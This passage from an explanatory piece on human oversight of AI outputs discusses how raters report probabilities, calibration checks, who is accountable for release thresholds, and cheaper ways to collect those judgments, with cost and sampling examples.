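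A threshold is reliable only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. A rater who believes 95% but reports 85% because of a confusing payment scheme would block a sentence that should pass. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a related problem in AI models that attach a confidence score to each label. The scores were no lower on the tasks where the models were least accurate, so good calibration on one task was little evidence of good calibration on the next. The paper recommends checking a small set of items with known answers for each new concept before trusting any threshold, and the same precaution makes sense for human raters.

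### Who is responsible for a 70%?

Reporting a distribution lets an overseer admit doubt, but also makes it easier to avoid taking a position. Suppose an overseer reports a 70% chance that an output is safe, the system releases it because the threshold is 65%, and it causes harm. The overseer can point to the 30%, while the manager who set the threshold can say they relied on the overseer's figure. A signed approval would at least make clear who made the decision.

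One solution is to divide the responsibility explicitly. The overseer is responsible for doing the checks and for giving probabilities that are reliable over many cases. A named person is responsible for the threshold, sets it before seeing the AI's recommendation, and records a reason for any exception. It may help to withhold the exact threshold from overseers. If they know it is 90%, those who want an output released can write 91%, which turns the probability back into a verdict.

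Developers can also check whether low confidence reflects real doubt. If a rater says 55% on 100 sentences and is right on 80 of them, the rater knows more than they admit. This check won't catch a rater who answers 50% without reading the sentence, because that rater may know nothing about it. Developers can catch that rater by mixing in hidden easy sentences, since someone who had done the work would rarely be so unsure about them.

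### Cheaper versions

Giving a single probability for a yes/no question takes only about 8 extra seconds, so it is the obvious choice when the task takes more than about a minute. A quality score is harder to simplify. If the developer only needs to know whether an answer is good enough to release, raters can give the probability that it scores above the required minimum. That probability would not be much use for training a model to predict the score itself.

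Asking for three points, such as a low value, a best guess and a high value, keeps some information about spread, but the developer shouldn't mix formats. In Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues' US survey, answers given as a median and quartiles implied less than half as much uncertainty as answers given in ten bins (1.30 against 3.36 on the same measure), although random assignment should have made the two groups' beliefs similar. A rater who switched from bins to points could therefore appear to have become much more certain when only the format had changed.

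With several possible labels, asking for the top two without percentages may keep most of the benefit and save time. The researchers who collected soft labels for photographs estimated that this would take six people 77 seconds in total, compared with 192 for the full reply. (The 77 seconds assumes that each part of the form takes equally long.)

Asking for full distributions on only a random sample of items also saves money. If one item in ten takes an extra 30 seconds, the average increase is 3 seconds per item, which cuts output by about 1% on the fact-checking task and 13% on the 20-second task. Raters shouldn't learn which items are in the sample until they have finished their research, or they may work harder on those items.

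A sample can show how unsure raters usually are and whether their probabilities are calibrated. The developer can also measure anchoring by randomly varying the AI's suggestion within the sample. With 200 sampled items and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a sample of that size would miss small changes. It also can't show which of the remaining labels are doubtful, so a developer who wants to send difficult cases to experts needs a probability for every item.

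Random samples can take longer per item because they jump between subjects. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) uses a simple formula for this cost when people check labels in biomedical text:

total time = items × time per item + switches × extra time per switch

Suppose each item takes 40 seconds and each change of subject adds 15 seconds. Checking 100 items takes about 71 minutes if they are sorted by subject into 20 groups, but 91 minutes if the subject changes every time. Grouping saves about a fifth of the time, but items on the same subject may share errors, so the developer learns less from each one.

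A developer could instead reserve full distributions for items that look difficult. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* similarly collected 11 votes for a typical object and up to 44 for an ambiguous one. A rater could start with one probability, then draw a histogram or do more research only if that first answer showed real doubt. But if all the raters have seen the same persuasive AI suggestion, an item may look easy even when their answers are wrong. Some of the budget should therefore go to randomly chosen items that raters judge without seeing the AI's answer.
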